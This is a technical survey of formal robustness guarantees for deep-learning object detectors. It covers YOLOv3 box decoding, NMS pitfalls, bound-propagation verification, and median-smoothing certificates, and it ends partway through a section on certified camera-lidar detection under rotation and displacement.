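# Formal guarantees for deep-learning object detectors: what certified robustness has and has not achieved

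## How object detectors work and what a guarantee about one must state

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, draws a rectangle around each one and names it. Engineers use detectors to find traffic signs from a moving car, and aviation researchers train them to find the runway during a landing approach. Most current detectors are deep neural networks trained on images that people have annotated.

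Like other neural networks, detectors can fail on images that look harmless. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists attacks that also work in the physical world, including printed patches that fool person detectors and clothing that hides its wearer from several detection systems. Researchers have developed defences, but one that stops every known attack may still fail against a new one. Certified robustness aims to prove mathematically that a detector's output stays correct for every altered image within stated limits. The proof is called a certificate, which here does not mean approval by a regulator.

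Testing cannot replace such a proof. A colour image of 300 by 300 pixels consists of 270,000 numbers. If each number can stay the same or move up or down by one step on the 0–255 scale, the number of possible images has more than 128,000 digits. The methods for reasoning about all these images at once come mostly from work on smaller problems. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, and most later work dealt with image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors have more parts, and these affect what anyone can prove.

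### From image to boxes

YOLOv3 makes a good example, since several of the later proofs concern it or a smaller relative. Redmon and Farhadi presented it in *YOLOv3* (2018). It is a one-stage detector: a single pass through one network produces all the boxes and all the scores. (Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions of interest and then classify them.)

YOLOv3 passes a 320 by 320 pixel image through a long series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values and applies a simple non-linear function to them. The layers reduce the image to a coarse grid of cells. YOLOv3 makes predictions on three such grids, which for this image size have 10 by 10, 20 by 20 and 40 by 40 cells. It makes three predictions per cell, which gives 6,300 candidate boxes however many objects the image contains. Each prediction starts from an anchor box, a fixed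 template rectangle. The nine anchors range from 10 by 13 pixels to 373 by 326. Redmon and Farhadi found them by clustering the boxes in COCO, a large collection of annotated photographs with 80 classes of object.

For every candidate the network outputs 85 numbers: four offsets, one score for how likely the box is to hold any object, and 80 class scores. The offsets tx, ty, tw and th turn the anchor into a box with centre (bx, by), width bw and height bh:

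bx = σ(tx) + cx
by = σ(ty) + cy
bw = pw · exp(tw)
bh = ph · exp(th)

Here (cx, cy) is the position of the cell in its grid, and pw and ph are the anchor's width and height. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, which keeps the centre of the box inside its cell. Suppose an object fills the square from pixel (10, 10) to pixel (30, 30). Its centre, (20, 20), is the middle of cell (2, 2) in the finest grid, where cells are 8 pixels wide. With the 16-by-30-pixel anchor, the network predicts this exact box if it outputs tx = ty = 0, tw = ln(20/16) ≈ 0.22 and th = ln(20/30) ≈ −0.41.

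Other detectors use different formulas. SSD, the one-stage detector that Liu, Anguelov and colleagues introduced in *SSD* (2015), shifts the centre in proportion to the anchor's size and produces 8,732 candidates from a 300-by-300 image. The formula also varies between versions of YOLOv3. *IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado and colleagues, 2026) verifies a version that replaces the exponential with the square of a doubled logistic function. These differences matter little to a user, but a proof must propagate its bounds through the exact formula the detector uses.

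Almost all the candidates are background or duplicates, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes them. It first drops every box with a confidence score below a threshold. Then it outputs the highest-scoring box that remains, deletes the boxes that overlap it too much, and repeats until no boxes are left. SSD does this separately for each class, with a score threshold of 0.01 and an overlap threshold of 0.45, and keeps at most 200 detections per image. The number of detections in the final list can't be known in advance.

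### Three ways to be wrong

The overlap in question is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(G, D) = area(G ∩ D) / (area(G) + area(D) − area(G ∩ D))

IoU is 0 for boxes that do not overlap and 1 for identical boxes. A detection usually counts as correct if it has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the ground-truth box, the rectangle that a human annotator drew. Redmon and Farhadi cite a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye. Their own detector, on images of 608 by 608 pixels, has an average precision of 57.9 at the 0.5 threshold and 34.4 at 0.75. Average precision (AP), the standard accuracy score for detectors, combines how many objects they find with how many of their detections are right. A certificate at an IoU of 0.5 therefore allows boxes that fit their objects quite loosely.

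A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label, but *Formal Verification of Deep Neural Networks for Object Detection* (Elboher, Raviv and colleagues, 2024) defines three kinds of failure for detectors. Let G1, …, Gm be the annotated objects in an image, D1, …, Dn the detections, and τ the IoU threshold.

- Missed object (misdetection): n < m, or ∃i ∀j: IoU(Gi, Dj) < τ. There are fewer detections than objects, or some object has no detection that overlaps it enough.
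- Wrong class (misclassification): n < m, or ∃i ∀j: IoU(Gi, Dj) < τ or class(Gi) ≠ class(Dj). Some object has no detection that both overlaps it enough and carries the right label.
- Invented object (overdetection): n > m, or ∃j ∀i: IoU(Dj, Gi) < τ or class(Gi) ≠ class(Dj). There are more detections than objects, or some detection matches no object in place and label.

Under these definitions every missed object also counts as a wrong class. Only the clause n > m detects duplicates, because two good boxes on the same object pass every IoU test. A robustness claim is a claim that a chosen failure condition is false for the detector's output on every image in some set S. One image in S that makes the condition true is enough to refute the claim.

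### Why a fixed box is not a safe box

To prove that a classifier keeps the correct label, one must show that the correct class's score stays higher than every other class's score. With ten classes, this gives nine inequalities, all linear in the network's outputs. The conditions for a detector are not this simple, as an example with two boxes shows.

Take the object from before, with ground truth (10, 10, 30, 30), where the first two numbers give one corner and the last two the opposite corner. The detector proposes two boxes for it, both with the right label:

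| Box | Corners | IoU with ground truth | Score, original image | Score, altered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (11, 10, 31, 30) | 0.905 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | (16, 10, 40, 30) | 0.467 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

A and B share 300 square pixels and together cover 580, so their IoU is 0.517. This exceeds the NMS threshold of 0.45, so NMS keeps only the box with the higher score. On the original image that is A, and the detection is correct. Suppose a perturbation raises B's score from 0.78 to 0.81 without moving either box. NMS now keeps B and removes A. Because B's IoU with the ground truth is below 0.5, the detector has missed the object, and B also counts as a false positive under the third condition.

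So even if a proof correctly showed that box A keeps its position, label and score of 0.80 under every allowed perturbation, the detector could still miss the object. A guarantee about the final output must account for every box that might displace another, and 6,300 candidates form nearly 20 million pairs. The guarantee also depends on the NMS threshold. At 0.55, both boxes would survive, and the detector would find the object but also report a false one beside it.

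Many verification methods avoid most of this by restricting the task. Elboher and colleagues assume one object and one predicted box, and leave out NMS. Brückner and colleagues also assume one object, but they consider all candidate boxes and output the one with the highest score. Their method therefore covers the choice between A and B but not the interactions among several objects. Work on runway detectors bounds the IoU itself, and a later statistical method for full-size YOLO models includes a proof step for NMS.

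### Which altered images the guarantee covers

The perturbation set is the collection of altered images that a certificate covers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) uses the usual definition, a ball containing every image x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, where x0 is the original image. Which images the ball contains depends on how one measures distance.

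With the maximum norm (written ℓ∞), ε limits the change to each pixel value separately, and all of them may change at once in any pattern. With the Euclidean norm (ℓ2), ε limits the square root of the sum of all squared changes, so an attacker can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the Euclidean limit is 0.36. An attacker who changes all 270,000 values of a 300-by-300 image equally can change each by less than a fifth of one step out of 255, but one who changes a single value can move it by about 92 steps. Because the same ε can describe very different sets of allowed changes under different norms, one cannot compare two certificates by their ε alone.

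Other sets have a single parameter. A brightness change adds the same amount b to every pixel value, with |b| ≤ ε, and contrast and motion blur work similarly. These sets are tiny compared with a ball. The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε contains every brightness change up to ε, so a proof for the ball also covers brightness, but the converse is false. However, brightness changes actually happen outdoors, and a verifier can handle a much larger ε for them.

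In a patch attack, the attacker may set the pixels in a small region to any values but cannot change the rest. Small balls of either kind do not contain the resulting images. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers about 1% of a 300-by-300 image and fits in 72,361 positions, and a guarantee against patches has to hold for every allowed position.

Each of these sets surrounds a single image, so a certificate for one photograph of a runway does not extend to the next. Researchers therefore report the share of test images for which the proof succeeds. Katz and colleagues considered a global version, which requires any two nearby inputs to give similar outputs. The verifier must then analyze two copies of the network together, and they could prove the property only for small networks.

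### Bounding the output of a network

A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many images, so it computes with whole sets of images at once. In bound propagation, it starts with limits on the pixels and calculates, layer by layer, the limits that the network's values must stay within. The activation function makes this harder. It is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

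A network with two hidden neurons shows what can go wrong. Its input x lies between −2 and 2, the neurons compute a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x), and the output is y = a − b. The claim to prove is that y never exceeds 1.2. This is true because y is 0 up to x = −1, rises to 1 at x = 0 and stays at 1.

The simplest method tracks an interval for each value. Since a lies between 0 and 3 and b between 0 and 2, y lies between 0 − 2 = −2 and 3 − 0 = 3. These limits are too loose to prove the claim. The upper limit of 3 combines a = 3, which needs x = 2, with b = 0, which needs x to be 0 or less. The method doesn't account for both neurons receiving the same input. This looseness accumulates across the layers of a deep network, and Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, acknowledge that the limits can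 be quite weak for networks in general. They instead train the network so that the intervals fit it well, which produces a different network.

CROWN, the method of Zhang and colleagues, keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each activation function between two straight lines. On the range in question, a lies below the line 0.75(x + 2), which joins its two end points, and b lies above the line x. Hence

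y ≤ 0.75(x + 2) − x = 1.5 − 0.25x ≤ 2.

In a larger network, CROWN substitutes such lines backwards, layer by layer, until the limit on the output is a linear function of the input pixels. A formula gives the largest value of a linear function over a ball, so no search is needed. For a ReLU that may be on or off, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower limit. In the example, slope 0 for b gives y ≤ 3, no better than intervals, and slope 0.75 gives y ≤ 1.5, the best available. By adapting the slopes to each neuron, Zhang and colleagues improved certified limits by up to 26% over a predecessor that had to use equal slopes above and below. They could handle a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

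The limit of 1.5 is still above 1.2, and no choice of slope will lower it enough. Branch and bound solves this by splitting the problem into two cases. If x ≤ 0, then b is exactly 0 and a is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on, so a = x + 1, b = x, and y is exactly 1. Both cases satisfy the claim, which completes the proof. In general, a verifier computes limits for each part and splits again wherever they are too loose. It can split the range of the input, which suits one-parameter changes such as brightness, or fix individual neurons to on or off, which Brückner and colleagues recommend when the input has many dimensions.

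A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question and so raises no false alarms. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of the field, draws a similar distinction. Intervals and CROWN are sound but incomplete. When they fail to prove a claim, as they did above with a true one, the result is "unknown". Adding branch and bound makes the verifier complete in theory, but every experiment has a time limit, and a timeout also leaves the answer unknown. Soundness in practice also depends on the implementation. Katz and colleagues proved their calculus sound and complete, but their program used rounded computer arithmetic, and they suggested replaying its solutions in precise arithmetic as one way to strengthen the guarantee.

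### Why exact proofs are expensive

Each ReLU is either on or off, so n undecided ReLUs can produce 2^n cases. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues had 300 ReLUs each, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90. The Reluplex solver could handle these networks because it never needed to split most of the neurons. No known method guarantees that so few splits will be enough in general, because the problem is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves any NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and an algorithm that did so for one could be used to solve all the others in polynomial time.

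Katz and colleagues argued this by translating 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. The problem is to determine whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause has the form "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r) is 1 when the clause holds and 0 when it does not. The network adds up these values for all clauses, so a verifier that can tell whether the sum can equal the number of clauses also solves the 3-SAT problem.

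*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) fixed errors in the original proof. In one of them, Katz and colleagues tried to force an input x between 0 and 1 to be close to 0 or 1 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε. But this sum is 0 at x = 0.5, so 0.5 also meets the requirement. The result still holds, and the paper strengthens it by showing that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. The repaired argument also shows why splitting works. Once the pattern of which ReLUs are on is fixed, the network is linear and the remaining problem is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, so all the difficulty is in choosing the pattern.

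NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out a proof for a particular detector. The theorem also covers only piecewise-linear networks. The exponential and logistic functions in the box formulas cannot be split into finitely many linear pieces, so verifying a detector involves difficulties outside the theorem's scope.

### Smoothing with random noise

Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs. To classify an image, one makes many copies, adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on each copy and takes a majority vote. This procedure defines a new, smoothed classifier, whose vote changes only gradually as the image changes, because two images that are close together produce largely the same noisy copies. If the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under the noise, it remains the winner for every perturbation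 of Euclidean length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, that radius is about 0.58. The method's main attraction is that the formula does not depend on the size of the network. However, each answer takes many runs, and one can only estimate p from samples, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original.

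### Four questions for every certificate

Published results on certified detection differ in so many ways that a claim such as "verified robust" means little without answers to the following questions.

1. Which detector does the proof cover? It may be the original, a smaller relative, a version with some layers exchanged for ones that are easier to verify, or a smoothed detector built around the original.
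2. Which perturbations does it cover? The answer needs the kind of set and its size: a limit per pixel value, a Euclidean limit, a brightness range, a patch of a given area, or a physical change such as a rotation of the camera.
3. Which property does it establish? A proof that one candidate box keeps its score is much weaker than a proof that the final list, after NMS, contains no missed, mislabelled or invented object.
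4. Is the guarantee worst-case or probabilistic? A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in the perturbation set, including one that an attacker picks. A probabilistic guarantee holds for a stated share of inputs drawn at random, say 99.9%, and an attacker is free to look in the remaining 0.1%. Smoothing is easy to misfile here. Its certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, and the chance of error comes only from estimating p.

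## Smoothing a full-size YOLOv3 with random noise

Chiang and colleagues built the first certified defence for object detectors in 2020. They applied randomized smoothing to YOLOv3 and two other full-size detectors without retraining them. They treated the network and its NMS step as one black box, so their certificates cover the final list of boxes. But those boxes come from a smoothed detector, which runs the original on 2,000 noisy copies of each image and finds fewer objects than the original does.

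### Why averaging gives weak bounds

Smoothing works well for classifiers because each noisy copy contributes a vote of 0 or 1, and no single vote can shift the average much. A box coordinate can lie anywhere across the width of the image. Let f(x) be one coordinate of the detector's output, with values between l and u, and let g(x) be its average over images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. From an earlier result on classifiers, Chiang and colleagues derive limits on this average for every perturbation δ of Euclidean length up to ε:

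l + (u − l) · Φ(z − ε/σ) ≤ g(x + δ) ≤ l + (u − l) · Φ(z + ε/σ), where z = Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l))

The experiments use σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, so ε/σ is 1.44. Suppose the image is 416 pixels wide and the left edge of a box has an average position of 208. Then z is 0, and the formula allows the average on an attacked image to be anywhere from 31 to 385. This range is useless as a guarantee, and it stays the same even if all the noisy copies put the edge within a pixel of 208.

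This is because the formula uses only the average. An average of 208 could also come from a detector that outputs 0 on half of the noisy copies and 416 on the other half. The formula has to allow for an attacker who raises the share of 416s from 50% to 92.5%, which would move the average to 385. The limits also depend on the object's position. For an edge with an average position of 20 pixels, they run from about 0 to 171, so objects near the border get stronger guarantees than objects in the middle for no good reason.

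The median avoids both problems. If 5% of the noisy copies give extreme values, the median hardly moves, while the average may move a long way. The median also doesn't require the limits l and u. For discrete outputs such as class labels, the median is a value the detector produced, whereas an average of labels 3 and 8 would be meaningless.

### The percentile lemma

Let h_p(x) be the p-th percentile of the coordinate over noisy copies of x, so that the median is h_50%(x). The lemma of Chiang and colleagues states that for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < ε,

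h_a(x) ≤ h_p(x + δ) ≤ h_b(x), where a = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ) and b = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

For the median, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0, so a = Φ(−1.44) ≈ 7.5% and b = Φ(1.44) ≈ 92.5%. For any attack within the limit, the median on the attacked image stays between the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs on the original. If 5% of the noisy copies put the left edge below 205 pixels and 5% put it above 211, the certified range lies within 205 to 211 pixels.

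The proof bounds a probability instead of bounding the coordinate directly, because the older result for classifiers gives a strong bound on probabilities. Let t be the coordinate's 92.5th percentile under noise on the original image, and let E(x) be the probability that the coordinate is at most t on a noisy copy of x. E is an average of zeros and ones, so by the classifier result a perturbation of length ε can lower Φ⁻¹(E) by at most ε/σ, which is 1.44 here. On the original image E is at least 92.5%, so Φ⁻¹(E) is at least 1.44. On the attacked image Φ⁻¹(E) is therefore at least 0, so E is at least 50% and the median is at most t. The same argument in the other direction gives the lower limit.

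Nobody can compute these percentiles exactly for a neural network, so Chiang and colleagues estimate them from 2,000 noisy copies. The number of samples that fall below the true 92.5th percentile follows a binomial distribution, so they can choose a sample far enough up the sorted list to lie above the true percentile with 99.999% confidence. By a normal approximation, this is about the 1,900th of the 2,000, and the matching lower limit is about the 100th, so the certificate uses roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles of the sample. The confidence applies to each limit separately. An image with 20 candidate detections has 200 limits, and the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 0.2%.

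### Turning a list of boxes into a fixed vector

The lemma applies to a single number, but a detector outputs a list of varying length in no fixed order. Taking the median of "the left edge of box 3" requires knowing which box is number 3 in each noisy copy. Chiang and colleagues encode every list as a vector with numbered slots, each holding four corner coordinates and a label. They fill unused slots with ∞ and then smooth every entry of the vector separately.

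The order of the boxes strongly affects how far the percentiles spread. If the detector misses the first of three cars in some noisy copies, the second car moves into slot 1 and the third into slot 2. The slots then mix different cars across copies, and their percentiles spread far apart. Sorting the boxes by score makes this worse, because noise changes the scores and two cars can swap places. Sorting by box centre is more stable, but a missing box still shifts all the later ones.

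To limit the damage, Chiang and colleagues also divide the boxes into bins by label, by location on a 3-by-3 grid, or by both, and encode each bin separately. With label bins, a dog that appears in only some of the noisy copies can't affect the car slots. Each slot in the car bin also contains either a car or nothing, so an attack can make the car disappear from the slot but can't relabel it there. A weakness of grid bins is that a box whose centre lies near a grid line may move from one bin to another.

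Padding with ∞ also determines when an object can be certified. The smoothed detector outputs a box if its slot is occupied in more than half of the noisy copies. A certificate requires a finite upper limit, so the slot must be occupied in about 95% of the copies. Many detected objects fall between these two levels and therefore cannot be certified.

Noise with σ = 0.25 shifts a typical pixel value by about 64 steps on the 0–255 scale, and YOLOv3's training data contained no such images. Chiang and colleagues therefore passed each noisy copy through a denoiser, a separate network that removes most of the noise, before running YOLOv3. The proof still holds because the lemma applies to any function of the noisy image, including one that denoises it first. They used DnCNN, which other researchers had already trained for this noise level.

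### Certified precision and recall

The lemma gives each coordinate of a box a lower and an upper limit. Chiang and colleagues try all 16 combinations of extreme coordinates to find the smallest IoU with the ground-truth box that these limits permit. A detection is certifiably correct if this IoU exceeds 0.5 and the label's limits coincide. For an object of 20 by 20 pixels that the detector locates perfectly, the test succeeds if each coordinate can move by 2 pixels either way (worst IoU 0.64) and fails at 3 pixels (0.49). For an object ten times as wide and high, the coordinates can move ten times as far, so small objects are much harder to certify.

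From these detections they compute two lower limits on accuracy under attack:

certified recall = certifiably correct detections / annotated objects
certified precision = certifiably correct detections / largest possible number of detections

The second denominator is an upper limit on how many boxes an attacker could make the detector output. A slot that holds a box in only a tenth of the noisy copies is normally empty in the output, but it still counts because the lemma cannot rule out an attack that fills it. Certified precision therefore accounts for false detections added by an attack, which many later verification methods do not cover.

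Certified AP combines certified recall and certified precision over five score thresholds, from 0.8 down to 0.1. Each threshold defines a slightly different detector, which needs its own smoothing run. With the best settings, certified recall at a threshold of 0.8 is 11.44% and certified precision is 29.73%. Their product gives 3.4 percentage points of AP. The lower thresholds add only 0.8 points, because they admit many more boxes that might be false. At 0.1, certified recall is 14.71% and certified precision has fallen to 10.14%.

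### Results on 5,000 images

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images with an IoU threshold of 0.5. For all three base detectors, they sorted by location and used both kinds of bins and the denoiser. Mask R-CNN extends the two-stage Faster R-CNN by also outlining each object.

| Base detector | AP, original | AP, smoothed | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
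| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

For YOLOv3, a separate comparison of settings gives slightly different values, 32.04% and 4.18%. Smoothing removes about a third of the original AP even without an attack. At a score threshold of 0.8, 91.93% of the smoothed detector's detections are correct, but it finds only 20.87% of the objects. The two-stage detectors are more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but have less than half its certified AP afterward. Chiang and colleagues found this surprising and did not explain it, but it shows that a more accurate detector is not always a better base for smoothing.

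The results depended heavily on the settings. With boxes sorted by score and not binned, YOLOv3 reached an AP of 17.60% and a certified AP of 1.24%. The best combination reached an AP of 32.04% and a certified AP of 4.18%, but removing its denoiser reduced these to 9.49% and 0.44%. Most of the guarantee therefore depends on how well the denoiser, a separate network, removes the noise.

Chiang and colleagues also varied the attack limit on the first 500 images, with a score threshold of 0.8. Without an attack, precision on these images was 89.30% and recall was 16.07%.

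| Attack limit ε | Range of percentiles for the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 to 65.5 | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 15.9 to 84.1 | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5 to 92.5 | 28.86% | 9.10% |
| 0.50 | 2.3 to 97.7 | 15.82% | 6.78% |

Precision falls faster than recall because the number of slots that an attack might fill grows quickly with ε. With 2,000 samples and 99.999% confidence, the highest percentile one can bound is about the 99.4th, which limits ε to roughly 0.63 at this noise level. Certifying a larger ε requires more samples or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes objects harder to detect.

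Running the detector on the 2,000 copies is also slow. Redmon and Farhadi report 22 milliseconds per image for YOLOv3 at its smallest standard input size. At that rate, one smoothed detection takes 44 seconds, not counting the denoiser. Processing copies in parallel shortens this time but does not reduce the total computation.

### How much an attacker may change

Chiang and colleagues do not give their input size. At 416 by 416 pixels, a standard size for YOLOv3, a colour image has 519,168 values. A perturbation with a Euclidean length of 0.36, spread evenly over them, changes each value by about an eighth of a grey level (one step on the 0–255 scale). The change would be about a sixth of a level at 320 by 320 pixels and a twelfth at 608 by 608.

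Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so rounding would erase such a change. An attacker limited to whole levels can change at most 8,427 colour values by one level each, which is 1.6% of the image, or all the values in a square of 53 by 53 pixels. Turning a single colour value from black to white has a length of 1, nearly three times the limit, whatever the size of the image. Brightening the whole image by one grey level has a length of 2.8, nearly eight times the limit. The certificate therefore does not cover stickers, changes in daylight or even one dead pixel on the camera's sensor.

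The limit is still not trivial, because detectors without a defence can fail under changes that are small on average. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) used perturbations of Euclidean length 1 to attack an ordinary SSD on street scenes from the KITTI driving dataset. Its AP fell from 79.8% to between 20.9% and 34.8%, depending on the attack. On runway images, two of the attacks reduced it from 95.1% to less than 3%. The images measured 1024 by 1024 pixels, so a perturbation of length 1 spread evenly would change each value by a seventh of a grey level. These attacks are still almost three times as long as the ones Chiang and colleagues certify against, and the certified figures fall steeply well before length 1.

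### What a failed attack shows

A certified AP of 4.2% is a lower bound, so the true worst-case AP could be much higher. Chiang and colleagues looked for evidence of this by attacking their own detector with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack on the classification part of detectors. They ran it for 20 steps with a perturbation inside the certified limit. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%, and they concluded that their bound is probably quite loose.

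The worst perturbation does at least as much damage as the attack did, and at most as much as the certificate allows. At a score threshold of 0.8, the certificate allows recall to fall from 20.87% to 11.44%. The true worst case lies somewhere between the attack's result and this limit, and one failed attack is not enough to determine where.

The bound is probably loose. The lemma is exact only for a function whose outputs change across a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, and nothing suggests that a detector behaves like this for every coordinate. The method also assumes attacks that a single perturbation probably can't achieve. It bounds each coordinate separately, then assumes that an attacker can push all four to their worst values at once. To bound precision, it assumes that one attack can fill every doubtful slot in the image and also ruin every box that lacks a certificate.

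However, the attack may also have been weak. It needs the gradient of the smoothed detector to find a harmful direction, and Chiang and colleagues estimated that gradient from 5 noisy copies per step, while the detector uses 2,000. The added noise is about 500 times as long as the permitted perturbation, so an estimate from so few copies may be very poor. DAG also targets class scores and was not designed for a detector that sorts boxes into slots and takes medians. In the paper's published reviews, one reviewer had asked for a powerful attack, ideally one tailored to the defence. DAG with noise sampling only partly meets that request. An attack that used more samples and more steps, and was designed to empty the slots, would be a more informative test.

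Even with a perfectly tight bound, certified AP could not exceed the roughly 32% AP that the smoothed detector achieves without an attack. A practical certificate would also need a smoothed detector that loses less accuracy from the smoothing.

### Smoothing since 2020

No later work seems to have reported a higher certified AP for smoothed detectors on ordinary two-dimensional images. In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues still described certified defences for object detection as being at an early stage, and median smoothing is the only smoothing method in their review of certified detectors. The COMMIT framework extends smoothing to rotations and displacements, but for detectors that combine a camera with a laser scanner. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) compare their statistical method with median smoothing, but they certify the original detector instead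 of a smoothed one.

Smoothing has improved considerably for other tasks, mainly through better denoisers. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) replaced custom-trained denoisers, like the one Chiang and colleagues used, with a diffusion model. Diffusion models learn to generate images by gradually removing noise, so they are very good denoisers. The switch improved certified accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for Euclidean limits up to 2. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the same idea to segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, and raised certified accuracy by 21 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues' certified AP fell by nine tenths when they removed the denoiser, so trying a diffusion model in front of a detector is an obvious next experiment.

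It might disappoint, though. In *Stochastic BIQA*, Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) used median smoothing to protect networks that rate image quality. They trained a small seven-layer denoiser specifically to keep the smoothed ratings in agreement with the original ones and with human judgements. DnCNN and diffusion-based denoisers were 10 to 100 times slower and agreed with human ratings about as well as the small one. However, a rating is one number per image, so blurred outlines may affect it less than they affect the edges of a box.

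In classification, *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also uses median smoothing, to protect a small network that chooses how much noise to add to each image. Adapting the noise might help detectors too, since a large car remains detectable under more noise than a distant pedestrian, but an image containing both would still get a single noise level.

Recent work on classifiers has also addressed the rigour and cost of smoothing. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) provides a proof for procedures that remove the noise in many steps and adjust each step to the image. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise would spread through a linear approximation of the network near the image. But the calculation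 produces a probability distribution over classes, so box coordinates would need a new derivation. Even with a tenfold speedup, a detector would still need the equivalent of about 200 runs per image.

Lébé and colleagues suggest an approach that needs no noise. They build an SSD almost entirely from layers that cannot amplify a change in their input, so a small perturbation of the image can cause only a limited change in the class scores. Under attacks of length 3 on Pascal VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, this detector kept an AP between 16.6% and 52.0%, while an ordinary SSD fell below 3%. Without an attack, the restricted detector had an AP of 56.6%, against 78.7% for the ordinary one. These are test results, not certificates, and the part of the network that predicts box coordinates is not restricted in this way. A proof about where the boxes end up would require restricting that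 part too and analyzing NMS.

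## Camera and lidar detectors under rotation and displacement

When the car ahead changes lanes, it turns relative to the vehicle behind it, and when it brakes, it comes closer. Both movements change the detector's input by more than the small Euclidean distances that Chiang and colleagues certified. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends median smoothing to such movements for driving systems that fuse camera images with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances and outputs a point cloud (a list of points in three-dimensional space). The certificates hold for every angle or distance in a stated range, with 95% confidence and under one unproved assumption, but they cover only a single car in a simulated scene.

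### One parameter, many changed values

Rotation and displacement each have one parameter: the angle by which the car ahead turns about its vertical axis, and the distance to that car. The attacker chooses the angle or the distance, and the scene then determines every pixel and lidar point. The possible inputs therefore form a curve in the input space, and the attacker cannot alter pixels one by one.

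But the curve is long. If 400 lidar points lie on the car and it moves 5 metres away, each point moves about 5 metres, so the Euclidean length of the whole change is about √400 × 5 = 100. With the noise level and sample size that Huang and colleagues used for displacements, smoothing can certify changes only up to a length of about 1.2. A ball of radius 100 would also be useless as a perturbation set because it contains point clouds with no car.

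*TSS* (2021) had already certified image classifiers against changes of this kind, known as semantic transformations. Its method needs a formula for the transformation, but no simple formula gives the new image and point cloud when a car turns and shows a different side. COMMIT needs only a program that can produce both for any chosen angle.

### From sampled angles to a whole range

COMMIT divides the long curve into pieces short enough for smoothing. Huang and colleagues split the rotation range from −30° to 30° into 600 intervals of 0.1°, and the distance range from 10 to 15 metres into 500 intervals of 1 centimetre. In the example above, a 1-centimetre step changes the point cloud by √400 × 0.01 = 0.2, well within the radius that smoothing can certify.

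Huang and colleagues run the detector on 1,000 noisy copies of the image and point cloud simulated at one end of each interval. The noise has standard deviation σx on the image and σp on the point coordinates. Both are 0.25 for rotations and 0.5 for displacements, though the method allows them to differ. They trained the detectors on noisy data, so they did not need a denoiser.

Let Mx be the largest Euclidean distance between the sampled image and any other image in the interval, and let Mp be the same for the point cloud. For any number that the detector outputs, the median at every angle in the interval lies between two percentiles at the sampled angle:

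lower percentile = Φ(−d), upper percentile = Φ(d), where d = √(Mx²/σx² + Mp²/σp²)

This is the percentile lemma of Chiang and colleagues with d in place of ε/σ. The proof rescales the point coordinates so that the noise is equally strong for both sensors, then treats the image and the point cloud as one vector. For example, if Mx is 0.2, Mp is 0.15 and both noise levels are 0.25, then d is 1, and the median confidence score anywhere in the interval is at least the 15.9th percentile of the scores at the sampled angle. The lowest of these bounds across all intervals holds for the whole range.

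The 95% confidence has to cover all 600 intervals together, so each may fail with a probability of at most 0.05/600. With 1,000 samples, this rules out limits below about the 0.9th percentile, and d can't exceed about 2.35. Even if the point cloud stayed the same, neighbouring images could differ by at most 0.59. Changing a single pixel by 35% of the full range in all three colours exceeds this. The small image size, 64 by 87 pixels, helps.

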